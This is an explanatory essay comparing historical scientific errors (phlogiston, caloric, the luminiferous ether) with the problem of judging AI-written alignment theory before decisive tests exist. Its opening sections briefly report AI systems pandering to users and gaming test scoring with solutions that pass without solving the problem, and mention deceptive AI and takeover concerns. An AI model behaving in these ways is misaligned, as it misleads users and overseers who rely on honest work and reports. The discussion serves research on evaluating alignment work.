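# Expert communities that accepted persuasive but wrong theories before decisive tests existed

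## Why past scientific errors are compared with judging AI-written theory

Expert communities in physics, chemistry, medicine, psychology and biology have at times accepted detailed theories that later proved wrong, and treatments that later proved useless or harmful. Often nobody could yet run the test that would have settled the matter. People may face a similar problem if AI systems write theories about how advanced AI will behave, because they may have to decide which theories to believe before anyone can run a decisive experiment.

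AI systems already write research papers and proposals, so far with mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on two questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers rejected both papers. For *TASTE*, a benchmark of research judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI safety researchers to compare AI-written proposals. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. LessWrong, an online forum that carries much writing on AI risk, adopted a policy on machine-written posts because it was receiving more and more of them. In a post there, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax warned that a growing number of people wrongly believed they had made a discovery with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.

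### What alignment means

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It arises because developers train a modern AI system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Training on large amounts of text and rewarding some responses over others adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, which may learn something other than what the developers wanted to teach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to each user's opinions because its developers trained it to say things users approve of. Another system exploited weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work by producing solutions that passed the tests without solving the problem.

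People can observe faults like these and correct them. Theories about advanced AI are harder to check because they mostly concern systems that do not exist yet. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that even once such systems exist, nobody could safely give a very capable one the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it did. Researchers therefore work with alignment proxies, measurable stand-ins such as an honesty evaluation, and must judge how strongly a good result on the proxy indicates the property they care about.

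AI research has no settled definition of alignment. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the literature contains many, some of them incompatible. A common definition covers an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if they have any, so most current research uses the narrower definition of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

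Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals behind the term. Some researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does the tasks people give it. Others call a system misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, even when it works exactly as its designers wished. A third group worries about systems that might take control away from people, and asks what outcomes a system is steering towards.

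These ideals can conflict. Researchers who care about reliability or misinformation welcome any method that stops chatbots from inventing facts. Someone worried about an AI takeover may object to the same method because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. So when two experts disagree about an AI-written theory of alignment, they may be disagreeing about what the theory has to explain, which no experiment can settle.

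### Three kinds of research, by how people check it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three kinds according to how people can evaluate it.

Carlsmith calls the simplest kind of evaluation "number go up", where the evaluator checks whether a precise measurement improved. His example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Some alignment research also takes this form. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude search for training methods that would reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. The methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. A reader can see that a score has risen without understanding why the method works. However, Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies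 for misalignment in the real world, so the rise still needs interpreting.

Normal science, in Carlsmith's usage, includes physics, biology and neuroscience. Evaluators ask whether the experiments were done well, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what else it predicts. He puts much alignment research in this group. For example, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave language models further training on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat that experiment, change the code, and check whether a proposed explanation predicts the new result. Carlsmith also includes mathematics, since mathematicians can reliably check proofs. He thinks judgement is weaker where experiments and formal methods are both scarce, and mentions economists, who often cannot run controlled experiments and must fit their theories to whatever data exist.

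Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people must judge by thinking and arguing, because neither experiment nor formal proof can check it in time. One of his examples is a 2019 analysis of "learned optimisation" by Hubinger and colleagues, who argued that training might produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal might differ from the one its developers intended. At the time, nobody had such a system to examine.

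The term describes how work can be checked, not how deep its ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. Work can also change category. As AI systems have grown more capable, researchers have begun to test hypotheses about deceptive AI that earlier writers could only argue about.

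Carlsmith thinks the human record in conceptual research is weak, so he expects AI-written work of this kind to be the hardest to evaluate. He bases this on the lasting disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics, and he describes his whole scheme as rough and highly simplified. Lasting disagreement is evidence that experts fail to agree, but not of how often they agree on something false, which is the greater danger if people are going to act on a theory. The main reason to look at the history of science is that it contains cases where experts agreed on a false theory.

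These cases match Carlsmith's category only loosely, though. Chemists and physicians constantly collected observations from laboratories and patients, but they sometimes lacked one that would distinguish the favoured theory from its rivals. Until they had one, they relied on arguments and the reputations of the people making them, much as readers of conceptual research do.

### Decisive tests

A decisive test is an observation or experiment whose result the informed parties would accept as settling whether a theory or treatment is right. Cassini (2015) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who wrote of an *instantia crucis* in 1620, and to Robert Hooke, who was the first to use the phrase *experimentum crucis*, or crucial experiment.

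The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) held that there are no crucial experiments in science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*. He argued that deriving a prediction from a theory always requires auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic doesn't show which, so a defender of the theory can blame an assumption. He also argued that even if scientists eliminate one of two rival theories, the survivor may still be false, because the true theory may be one that nobody has thought of.

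Scientists have often relied on crucial experiments despite knowing their limits. In the mid-nineteenth century, Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault investigated the speed of light in water, which the particle theory required to be higher than in air and the wave theory required to be lower. Cassini finds that both men understood the limits Duhem would later describe and still regarded their results as crucial. He concludes that an experiment can be crucial without being decisive. Weber (2009), in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments*, replies to Duhem more directly, arguing that it is too strong to assume that experimental scientists may use only deduction. If they may also reason inductively, a well-controlled experiment could give them sufficient reason to prefer one hypothesis to the others.

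Defining a decisive test as one that informed parties would accept avoids the demand for logical proof, but those parties can misjudge a test. They may all accept one that measures the wrong thing because they share a mistaken assumption, or some may refuse one that should have satisfied them because they have a reputation to lose. Historians can therefore disagree, and sometimes do, about when a theory first faced a decisive test.

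### False acceptance and false rejection

An expert community can accept a wrong theory (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). Unless the evidence improves, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Referees who ask for stronger proof, for example, will accept fewer wrong theories but also reject more correct ones. Even a long list of false acceptances therefore cannot show by itself that the experts should have been more sceptical, because the same scepticism applied everywhere would also have led them to reject some correct theories.

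Experts can also withhold judgement. An astronomer can usually do so for decades, but a physician with a sick patient has to choose a treatment, and a company with a finished AI system has to decide whether to release it. A mistake also tends to do more harm in medicine or AI than in astronomy. Bowkis and colleagues, who cite nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the ether as an example of unreliable expert judgement, argue that science has generally recovered from such errors through repeated trial and correction. They doubt that alignment research can count on this. An over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

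### When no test existed, and when experts failed to use one

The statement that experts believed a wrong theory "before it could be tested" can describe quite different situations.

Sometimes no test was possible because the instruments did not exist, the theory was too vague to yield a prediction, or the thing it described lay in the future. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which theory to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes choices that the evidence leaves open only for now from choices that all possible evidence would leave open. Waiting or building better instruments can help only with the first kind.

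In other cases, a test was possible but nobody ran it. Comparing patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not requires organisation and careful records, but no scientific breakthrough. Doctors may skip the comparison because they are already confident in the treatment, or because they think it wrong to withhold it from anyone. Such errors reveal little about the limits of human judgement when evidence is unavailable, because the doctors could have gathered the evidence.

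In some cases, somebody did run a test, but others ignored or suppressed the result. The fault then lay with journals, professional hierarchies or governments, and better instruments would not have helped.

The boundaries between these situations are not always clear. A test may look impossible only because nobody has thought of it yet, and designing one can be a scientific achievement. A theory may also pass through all of these situations, as could easily happen with theories about AI. A claim that nobody can test this year may become testable when a more capable model appears, and researchers used to arguing about it may be slow to notice.

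The cases in which no test was possible are the closest parallel to judging AI-written theory. The others are warnings about what institutions do with tests they could run or have already run.

### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can make cases from different sciences comparable:

1. What made the theory persuasive?
2. What evidence did it have at the time?
3. Who dissented, and why?
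4. When did a decisive test become possible?
5. What ended the theory's acceptance?

A theory's persuasiveness and the evidence for it need to be assessed separately, because a theory can win support through its detail, its mathematical elegance or its author's fame when there is little observational evidence for it. A theory that now looks absurd may also have fitted the facts known at the time rather well. Anyone assessing that evidence has to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome foreseeable once it is known.

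Nearly every theory has had opponents, so why they objected matters more than the fact that they did. A critic who identified the actual flaw shows that contemporaries could have found it, while opposition from someone who preferred another wrong theory or disliked the author is much weaker evidence of that.

The fourth and fifth answers together help explain why a theory lasted. If it collapsed soon after a decisive test became possible, it had probably survived because there was no such test, but if it lasted another thirty years, there was some other reason.

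### False theories and ineffective treatments

A theory can be false and still useful. Relativity showed that Newton's mechanics is incorrect, but engineers still rely on it because its errors are negligible at ordinary speeds. The people who accepted it got nearly all their calculations right, even though they were wrong about what the world is like. A theory of AI behaviour could be useful in the same limited way, predicting what present systems do but failing for more capable ones. Its users would need to know where it stops working, which they could not learn from its success on present systems.

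Adopting an ineffective treatment is a different kind of error from accepting a wrong theory, because it is a mistake about what happens to patients, not about why it happens. Nineteenth-century sanitary reformers wrongly blamed disease on foul air, but the sewers they built helped to control cholera. Physicians can also understand part of a disease correctly and still choose a therapy that does not help. Evidence that a treatment works is therefore only weak support for the theory behind it, and a plausible theory is only a weak reason to expect the treatment to work. Similarly, when a training method raises an AI system's benchmark scores, the improvement may be real even if the researchers' explanation of it is wrong.

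## Phlogiston and caloric in chemistry and heat

Phlogiston was a hypothetical substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought combustible materials contained and released when they burned. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl gave the theory its influential form early in the century, building on the work of Johann Becher. By 1766 it had become the most influential theory in chemistry, according to Blumenthal and Ladyman's *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (2017). Over the next thirty years most chemists gave it up for Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen, a change that historians call the chemical revolution. Lavoisier's system also included a hypothetical substance, a fluid of heat called caloric, which physicists used with some success until about 1850.

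### Burning, rusting, smelting and breathing as one process

Stahl's followers regarded a metal as a compound of phlogiston and a powdery earth called a calx. When a metal rusted, or turned to powder on strong heating, its phlogiston escaped and left the calx behind. Charcoal burns away almost entirely, so they took it to be nearly pure phlogiston. They explained smelting by saying that the charcoal passed its phlogiston to the calx in the ore and turned it back into metal.

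The theory also explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar. Air could absorb only so much phlogiston, and burning stopped when the air was full. Animals added more phlogiston to the air by breathing it out. Something had to clean the atmosphere, and Stahl thought plants did this. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* reprints a passage in which Joseph Priestley, an English minister who discovered several gases, reports that vegetation restored spoiled air by removing the "superfluous phlogiston".

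Stahl supported his theory with experiments. Molten tin forms an ash on its surface, and when he stirred in a little fat or resin, the ash became tin again. He also made sulphur by combining vitriolic (sulphuric) acid with powdered charcoal. The acid does not burn and sulphur does, so his followers concluded that inflammable matter had passed from the charcoal into the acid.

Blumenthal and Ladyman consider this interpretation rational for its time, and they attribute the theory's wide acceptance to such apparent successes and the lack of an adequate rival. But the experiments showed at most that some substance had moved, and nobody could isolate it or establish that it was phlogiston. Chemists also knew that the calx of mercury was an exception, because it turned back into metal when heated without any charcoal to supply the phlogiston.

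### The weight of burnt metals

A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, although a metal that loses phlogiston ought to become lighter. Some chemists knew about this weight gain long before Stahl. In 1630 Jean Rey gave roughly the right explanation, that air attaches itself to the calx, but few people read his book.

Defenders of phlogiston tried to explain why metals gain weight when heated to form a calx. Stahl suggested that a calx was heavier because it was denser, although Robert Boyle had already found calces to be less dense than metals. In 1764 Jean-Pierre Chardenon proposed that phlogiston was inherently light and lifted whatever contained it. A critic replied that Chardenon would have to face every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation. In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau made the problem worse by showing that metals in general gain weight when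 they form a calx. He suggested that phlogiston buoyed metals up because it was lighter than air, but other chemists did not take up his idea.

In 1774 Lavoisier published experiments in which metals heated in closed vessels gained about as much weight as the air lost. Priestley then heated the calx of mercury with a burning lens and collected a new gas, which he called "dephlogisticated air" because it seemed able to absorb more phlogiston than ordinary air. Lavoisier identified this gas as the part of the air that metals absorb, treated it as a simple substance, and later named it oxygen. In his theory metals were simple substances and calxes were compounds, which reversed the older account, as *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) explains.

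| Process | Phlogiston theory | Lavoisier's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | Charcoal releases phlogiston into the air | Charcoal combines with oxygen |
| A metal becomes a calx | The metal loses phlogiston | The metal absorbs oxygen |
| Charcoal smelts an ore | The calx takes phlogiston from the charcoal | The charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
| An animal breathes | The lungs give off phlogiston | The body takes up oxygen |

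The weighings removed the main evidence for phlogiston by showing that a different substance was passing in and out of the metal. They did not refute the theory, because a metal might release phlogiston and absorb air at the same time. Lavoisier also could not yet explain why some metals give off an inflammable gas (now called hydrogen) when they dissolve in dilute acid. His opponents had an explanation, since Henry Cavendish had interpreted the gas in 1766 as phlogiston escaping from the metal. Claude-Louis Berthollet, later one of Lavoisier's chief allies, told Guyton in 1785 that he had defended phlogiston as long as Lavoisier could not account for the gas.

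Ball (2015), in *Throwing the book at bad ideas*, objects to portraying phlogiston as a mere obstacle to the discovery of oxygen, as some historians and scientists do. Ball argues that people keep an old theory because they think it explains things better than the alternatives, which fairly describes Berthollet before 1785. The theory did do some harm, however. Stahl denied that air could combine with solids, and Blumenthal and Ladyman (2018), in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791*, cite Antoine Fourcroy, a chemist of the period, who thought that enthusiasm for Stahl had led chemists to neglect earlier work showing that it could.

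### Priestley's red lead and the composition of water

If the inflammable gas was phlogiston, a calx heated in it should absorb the gas and become metal. Priestley tested this by using a burning lens to heat red lead, a calx of lead, in a vessel of the gas standing over water. The gas almost completely disappeared and the calx turned into lead. Ammonia disappeared rather less, and other gases did not disappear in this way. The Royal Society heard his report, *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air*, in June 1783. He wrote that he could not doubt that "the calx was actually imbibing something from the air".

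This was a successful novel prediction. Nobody had used the result to build the theory, and the experiment could easily have contradicted it. Hasok Chang recounts in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that the philosopher Alan Musgrave treats it as the high point of the phlogiston programme.

Lavoisier soon explained the same result without phlogiston. Cavendish had exploded hydrogen with oxygen and obtained water, with no loss of weight, and his assistant Charles Blagden described the work to Lavoisier in Paris that June. Lavoisier argued that red lead, like other calces, must lose weight when it becomes metal because it gives up oxygen. In Priestley's vessel, this oxygen had combined with the hydrogen to form water. Priestley had missed this water because he had worked over a trough of water, although he had written in 1774 that he always used mercury where water might affect the result.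 When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water.

Knowing the composition of water also resolved Berthollet's difficulty. A metal in dilute acid takes oxygen from the water and releases the hydrogen, so the gas need not have come from the metal.

Chang points out that Lavoisier's theory had led him to expect an acid from burning hydrogen, and that he had tried repeatedly to produce one. He accepted that water is a compound after Cavendish found that burning hydrogen produced water. Cavendish could also explain this result, by supposing that hydrogen was water with phlogiston added and oxygen was water with phlogiston removed. When the gases met, the phlogiston passed from one to the other and left only water. In 1784 he wrote that phlogiston explained everything at least as well as Lavoisier's theory and that experiments could hardly decide between them.

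### Kirwan's surrender and Priestley's refusal

The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan defended a more definite version of the theory, in which phlogiston was hydrogen and metals contained it. In his account, a metal forming a calx absorbed oxygen, which united with the hydrogen inside to make "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). This explained the weight gain and implied that calces should release fixed air, but chemists found that they did so only when carbon was present as an impurity.

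In 1791 Kirwan admitted in two letters that he knew of no clear experiment in which hydrogen and oxygen formed fixed air, and that he therefore could not show that metals contained hydrogen. He wrote in French, "I lay down my arms", and abandoned phlogiston. *Richard Kirwan a [united] Irish man of science in Europe* (2024) records that several publications announced his surrender.

Priestley never gave up phlogiston. When he exploded hydrogen with oxygen, he usually obtained some acid as well as water, and he argued that the gases had formed the acid and that the water had been in them all along. Cavendish had already traced the acid to nitrogen mixed with the gases, but Priestley insisted that his gases were very pure. When an experiment produced only water, he suggested that the acid had escaped because it was so volatile. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that he could have defended his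 views indefinitely against almost any experimental evidence, and that this is why no other leading supporter of phlogiston adopted them.

Kirwan and Priestley had access to much the same experiments. Kirwan gave up phlogiston because he had committed himself to a claim that chemists could check, whereas Priestley kept adding auxiliary assumptions and was still defending the theory when he died in 1804.

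### Lavoisier's errors, and whether chemists gave up phlogiston too early

Lavoisier wrongly believed that oxygen made substances acidic, and the name he gave it means "acid-generator". Muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid) yielded no oxygen, but he was so confident that better techniques would extract some that he listed the "muriatic radical", the substance he expected to remain, among his simple substances. The acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine. By 1789 Berthollet had concluded that prussic acid almost certainly contained no oxygen either.

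Lavoisier's account of the heat of combustion was also wrong. He thought that oxygen gas held a large store of caloric, which it released on combining with a fuel. Berthollet told him that gunpowder was a difficulty for this account because it burns well without oxygen gas. Chemists also found that many substances burn in chlorine, with no oxygen involved.

Chang argues from such failures that historians have judged the contest unfairly, treating each fault in the phlogiston theory as fatal and excusing Lavoisier's as incidental. He finds it hard to say which theory fitted the known facts worse, and denies that chemists changed sides as quickly or unanimously as is usually claimed. He lists 24 scientists who resisted Lavoisier or stayed neutral, including James Watt and Humphry Davy, and not all of them were old men set in their ways. The list slightly overstates resistance after Lavoisier's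 textbook of 1789, since it includes Bergman, Scheele and Macquer, who had died by then.

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang argues more broadly that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. He thinks it could have prepared the way for later ideas of chemical energy, and that it has something in common with the electron. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes the general view behind this argument, that science benefits from maintaining several incompatible systems in the same field.

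Blumenthal and Ladyman reply that chemists did try several phlogiston theories side by side for a quarter of a century, and that all of them failed. By the late 1780s each leading supporter had his own theory, which the others rejected. Chang had described Cavendish's 1784 version as free of contradictions, but Blumenthal and Ladyman find that phlogiston had four different roles in it. In Cavendish's theory, hydrogen also contained water, although he had measured it as thousands of times lighter than water. They add that he never weighed the materials in the experiments that would have exposed the problem, although he owned a very accurate balance.

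They also reject the comparison of phlogiston with electrons. Chang defends the idea that hydrogen is water plus phlogiston by noting that water yields hydrogen when it takes up electrons in electrolysis. But the same reaction also produces hydroxide ions, which Chang treats as a by-product even though they make up more than 90% of the products by weight.

Chang is right that both theories must be judged by the same standard, and his examples show that Lavoisier's was far from flawless. But Lavoisier's account of what substances consist of did not depend on his account of acidity or heat, so chemists could correct those parts and keep the rest. Supporters of phlogiston had no such stable core. No single decisive test ended the dispute, but Blumenthal and Ladyman place the turning point in 1785 and consider the case for Lavoisier's theory overwhelming by 1790–1791, when more and more chemists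 were changing sides. If their dating is right, chemists did not give up phlogiston too early, and those who accepted it before the mid-1780s were mostly reasoning well from the evidence they had.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Boantza and Gal quote James St John, who accepted the oxygen theory, as remarking in 1788 that the matter of heat remained the same "whether we call it phlogiston, caloric, or in plain English, fire". Lavoisier still treated heat as a substance in his 1789 textbook, where he defined caloric as a weightless fluid that could penetrate any material, according to *About the Evolution of the Concept of Heat and Thermal Energy* (2022).

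Physicists supposed that particles of caloric repelled one another, which explained why heat spreads from hot bodies to cold ones and why most things expand when they get warmer. They also thought caloric could be latent, meaning that a body held it without becoming hotter. This explained why melting ice takes in a great deal of heat while staying at 0 °C.

The theory's most striking success concerned the speed of sound. Newton had derived the formula v = √(P/ρ) for sound in air, where P is the air's pressure and ρ its density. At 0 °C and normal pressure, P is 101,325 pascals and ρ is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre, so the formula gives about 280 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 331. Newton knew his result was too low and suggested, among other things, that sound crosses the solid particles of the air instantly.

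A sound wave is a series of small compressions and expansions, and it travels faster if the air resists compression more strongly. Newton had assumed that pressure rises in proportion to density, which is true if the temperature stays constant. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that the temperature changes, and he published his correction in 1816. In his explanation, compression warms the air by turning some latent caloric into sensible caloric, and the next expansion follows too quickly for the caloric to escape. This warming makes the pressure rise more than Newton had assumed.

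To find out how much more, Laplace needed one measurable quantity. Air that is free to expand needs about 1.4 times as much heat to warm by one degree as the same air in a rigid container. Believers in caloric could explain this, because expanding air would store some of the added caloric in latent form. In simplified form, the argument then runs as follows:

1. Let some air at 0 °C expand freely while it warms by one degree. Its volume grows by 1/273, and it takes in 1.4 units of caloric, where one unit would warm it by one degree in a rigid container.
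2. Squeeze it quickly back to its original volume, so that no caloric escapes.
3. The air now has its original volume and 1.4 extra units of caloric, so it must be 1.4 degrees warmer than at the start.
4. Its pressure is therefore 1.4/273 higher, although the squeeze raised its density by only 1/273.

Pressure therefore rises 1.4 times as much as Newton assumed, and the formula becomes v = √(1.4 × P/ρ). Multiplying 280 by the square root of 1.4, about 1.183, gives 331 metres per second. The figure of 1.4 is modern. Laplace had rougher measurements, so his first result did not match the measured speed as closely.

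### Carnot, Rumford, Joule and Clausius

The theory of engines also grew partly out of caloric theory. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water mill. He thought that caloric did work as it fell from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as water does in turning a wheel, and that none of it was lost. He concluded, as physicists still do, that no engine working between two given temperatures can do more work from the same heat than an ideal reversible one, which can run backwards and return the heat to the boiler. A better engine could drive the reversible one backwards and have work left over without using up any heat, which would be perpetual motion.

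The rival theory that heat is a motion of particles had existed all along, and an important experiment supporting it predates Carnot. In 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, described boring a cannon under water with a blunt tool. The friction eventually boiled the water, and the supply of heat seemed to have no limit. Rumford argued that a body could not supply a material substance for ever.

Defenders of caloric replied that the boring might have squeezed latent caloric out of the metal. Rumford had anticipated this objection and checked that the metal shavings needed as much heat as solid metal to warm by one degree. His opponents could answer that this did not measure how much caloric the shavings contained in total. Rumford also had no theory that could replace caloric in calculations such as Laplace's.

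In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. He used falling weights to turn a paddle wheel in an insulated vessel of water, and measured how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had found that 772 foot-pounds of work warmed a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, within about 1% of the modern value. Other methods gave similar figures. The experiments required great precision because the water warmed by only about half a degree. The results showed that work produces heat at a fixed rate, which would be very hard to explain if heat were a substance that could not be created.

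Joule's result seemed to contradict Carnot's, since Carnot had assumed that an engine passes on all the heat it receives. Rudolf Clausius resolved the conflict in 1850. In his account, an engine that takes in 100 units of heat and turns 20 into work passes on only 80. To recover Carnot's conclusion, he replaced the conservation of caloric with a new principle, that heat does not pass by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Physicists could then give up caloric and keep the best results it had helped them reach.

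### What the successes were evidence for

Caloric is a standard example in the pessimistic induction, the argument that because many successful past theories were false, present ones probably are too. The philosopher Stathis Psillos answers that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. He argues that the laws of heat measurement, Laplace's treatment of sound and Carnot's theory of engines depended on approximately true claims that later physicists kept, not on heat being a material substance.

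Chang disagrees, arguing in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003) that beliefs about material caloric that physicists later rejected were central to the theory's successes.

Part of the dispute concerns what the scientists themselves believed. Lavoisier wrote of caloric that "we are not obliged to suppose this to be a real substance", and that it was enough to regard it as the cause that pushes particles apart. Blumenthal and Ladyman read this as an attempt to protect his chemistry from changes in the theory of heat. Chang sees it as the customary lip service to caution from someone who put caloric at the centre of his system. Dubian Cañas proposes to settle the matter by assessing how well each side reconstructs what Lavoisier and the Scottish chemist Joseph Black said about whether heat is a material substance.

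Even a clear answer about their beliefs would not show which premises the calculations needed, but this can be checked for the speed of sound. Laplace needed two facts that are still part of physics: rapid compression warms air, and air takes more heat to warm when it is free to expand. He also assumed, wrongly, that air holds a definite quantity of caloric, which together with its volume fixes its temperature. When air expands as it warms, some of the heat is used to push back the surrounding air and is no longer contained in the air that expanded.

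The false assumption did no harm because the squeeze in step 2 puts work back into the air. For the tiny compressions in a sound wave, this almost exactly equals the work the air did while expanding, so counting units of caloric gives the right answer. In larger changes the two amounts can differ, and the method fails. The agreement with measurement was therefore good evidence that sound warms and cools the air as it passes, but not that heat is a fluid, since a theory of heat as motion gives the same speed.

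This supports Psillos on what the prediction logically required. Chang is more convincing on how physicists arrived at it, because the idea of squeezing out latent caloric gave Laplace a reason to expect the warming and a way to calculate it. Whether the prediction was novel depends on the definition. Physicists had known the measured speed for more than a century, so Laplace was explaining an old discrepancy. But nobody had designed caloric to remove that discrepancy, so the prediction counts as novel if the test is whether the fact was used to build the theory.

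Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suggests that dropping a word can hide a continuity between theories. Entropy, which Clausius introduced later, is a good candidate for what continued from caloric theory. In Carnot's ideal engine, as much entropy reaches the cold body as leaves the hot one, which is what Carnot believed about caloric. The entropy of the air in Laplace's sound wave also stays nearly constant. In these special cases, Carnot and Laplace were using a quantity that really is conserved, but they mistook it for heat.

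## The ether and the vortex atom in nineteenth-century physics

The ether was a hypothetical medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all space and carried light, as air carries sound. In *A Sense of Crisis*, Kragh (2014) writes that most of them considered it indispensable and argued only about its nature. From 1867, a group of mainly British physicists also tried to explain atoms as permanent whirls in such a medium, a theory known as the vortex atom. Experiments supported the ether strongly but indirectly, whereas the vortex atom attracted most of its followers through its mathematics.

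### Why light seemed to need a medium

Most eighteenth-century physicists followed Newton in treating light as a stream of particles, which could cross empty space. Around 1800 Thomas Young revived the wave theory with experiments on interference, in which two beams of light produce dark bands where they overlap. Waves can produce these bands because the crests of one can cancel the troughs of another, whereas two streams of particles should give more light everywhere they overlap.

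Every wave then known was a movement of some material, such as air, water or a string. Light takes about eight minutes to arrive from the Sun, so if it is a wave, it seemed that something in between had to be moving during that time. James Clerk Maxwell, who identified light as an electromagnetic wave in the 1860s, argued that energy that has left the Sun but not yet reached the Earth must be somewhere, and he thought it had to be in a medium. Falconer (2019), in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, links the rise of ether theories to the return of the wave theory and to Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism.

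The ether had to have odd properties. Polarised light showed that light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. A fluid cannot carry such waves through its interior, because nothing pulls a displaced layer back, so the ether seemed to be an elastic solid. Yet the planets moved through it without slowing down. George Gabriel Stokes suggested that the ether might be springy under the very rapid vibrations of light but give way to slower bodies. Pitch behaves in much the same way, since it shatters under a hammer but flows over months.

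### The bright spot and the moving water

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a mathematical wave theory of light for a prize of the Academy of Sciences in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured a particle theory and showed that Fresnel's theory had a consequence he thought absurd. If a small source of light shines on a round disc, there should be a bright spot in the middle of the disc's shadow, because waves from all round the edge travel equally far to that point and arrive in step. François Arago tried the experiment and saw the spot. The prediction was especially convincing because an opponent had derived it to discredit the theory.

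Fresnel based another prediction on the assumption that a moving transparent body carries along some of the ether inside it. He made this assumption to explain Arago's finding that a prism bends starlight equally whether the Earth is moving towards the star or away from it.

He could calculate how much. Light travels n times more slowly in a material than in empty space, where n is the material's refractive index. If the ether is equally stiff everywhere, the speed of a wave falls with the square root of the ether's density, so the ether inside must be n² times as dense as outside. Fresnel assumed that the body carries only the surplus, which is n² − 1 parts out of every n². Light inside should therefore gain only a fraction of the body's speed:

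1 − 1/n²

For water n is about 1.33, which makes the fraction about 0.44.

Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851. He split a beam of light and sent the two halves through tubes of flowing water, one with the current and one against it. He then recombined them to form fringes, the light and dark bands of an interference pattern. If the water had carried the light along completely, the fringes would have moved by about 0.46 of their spacing. Fresnel's fraction implied a shift of about 0.20, and Fizeau measured about 0.23. In 1886 the American physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment more precisely and measured Fresnel's fraction as about 0.43.

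Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence for the ether. A theory built on it had predicted the speed of light in moving water decades before anyone measured it. Experiments showed that light behaves as a wave and that moving water changes the speed of light through it by a particular fraction of the water's own speed. Physicists inferred a medium from these results and from the example of every other wave they knew. The evidence supported less than they thought, much as Laplace's success with the speed of sound did not establish that heat is a fluid. But Bowkis and colleagues go too far when they write that physicists accepted the ether "despite the lack of supporting evidence", unless they mean only that nobody had detected the ether separately from its effects on light.

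### Michelson and Morley's expected shift

In Fresnel's theory, the ether stood still except inside transparent bodies, so the Earth should have been moving through it at about 30 kilometres per second, its speed round the Sun. In 1887 Michelson and Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves at right angles to each other, reflected them back and watched the interference fringes where they met. With repeated reflections, each half travelled about 11 metres out and 11 metres back.

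Light travelling along the line of the Earth's motion would lose more time on the slow leg of its journey than it gained on the fast one. The loss is equivalent to an extra distance of 2L × v²/c², where L is the 11 metres, v is the Earth's speed and c is the speed of light. Light travelling across that line would also lose time, because it has to slant to meet a moving mirror, but only half as much. The two beams should therefore differ by L × v²/c².

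The Earth's speed is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is one part in a hundred million. Multiplying this by 11 metres gives 110 nanometres, a fifth of the 550-nanometre wavelength of yellow-green light. Turning the apparatus through a right angle would exchange the roles of the beams, changing a lead of one-fifth of a wavelength into an equal lag. The fringes should then shift by 0.4 of their spacing.

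Michelson and Morley mounted the apparatus on a stone slab floating in mercury and watched the fringes as it slowly turned. They reported that any shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4 of a fringe, and probably less than a fortieth.

This result contradicted a stationary ether, but physicists had other ether theories. Stokes had proposed that the Earth drags the nearby ether with it, in which case there would be no motion through the ether to detect. His theory had trouble explaining aberration, a small yearly change in the apparent positions of the stars that is easy to explain with a stationary ether.

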